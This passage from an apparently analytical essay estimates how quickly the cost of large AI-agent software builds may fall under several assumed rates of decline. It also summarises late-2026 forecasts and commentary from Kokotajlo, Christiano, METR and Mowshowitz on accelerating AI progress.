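| 2-fold (assumed) | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
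| 4.7-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, software repairs) | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 73-fold (Ruiloba Portilla, a general index of AI ability) | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The rate at which cost falls matters even more here than the exponent, and it is just as uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold figure is a median across several levels of ability. When he weighted the estimates by their precision, he got a 32,000-fold fall per year, or 27-fold if he left out one unusual level. The estimate for software repairs was also consistent with no fall at all, in which case the larger program would never become affordable.

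The exponent also determines how quickly the affordable program size grows. If costs halve each year, as assumed, a fixed budget buys a program twice as large each year with an exponent of 1, but only 41% larger with an exponent of 2. After five years, the affordable program is 32 times as large with an exponent of 1 and less than six times as large with an exponent of 2.

Agents could become capable of such work long before it gets cheap. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, agents could do a task ten times as long after about 13 months, but the cost would take 3.3 to 6.6 years to come down at the assumed rate. In the meantime, only customers with large budgets could pay for it. Tokens could also get cheap before agents can do the work, because lower prices don't help an agent whose repairs introduce as many defects as they remove.

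### What recent forecasts rely on

Several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, but apparently not because of large builds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown. According to the article, most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

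Mother Jones describes a METR report published on 5 November as the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast on well-specified tests as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

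The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on a graph of Anthropic's internal capability index.

Errors in converting lines to human time hardly affect these forecasts, because the index doesn't depend on program length. These errors matter more for direct estimates of how large a project agents can finish. Adamczewski cites his own results and Carlini's compiler as reasons to take very large builds seriously. But it still seems "crazy" to him that AI could rebuild the largest software projects, which took hundreds of people many years, and he is very uncertain whether it could.
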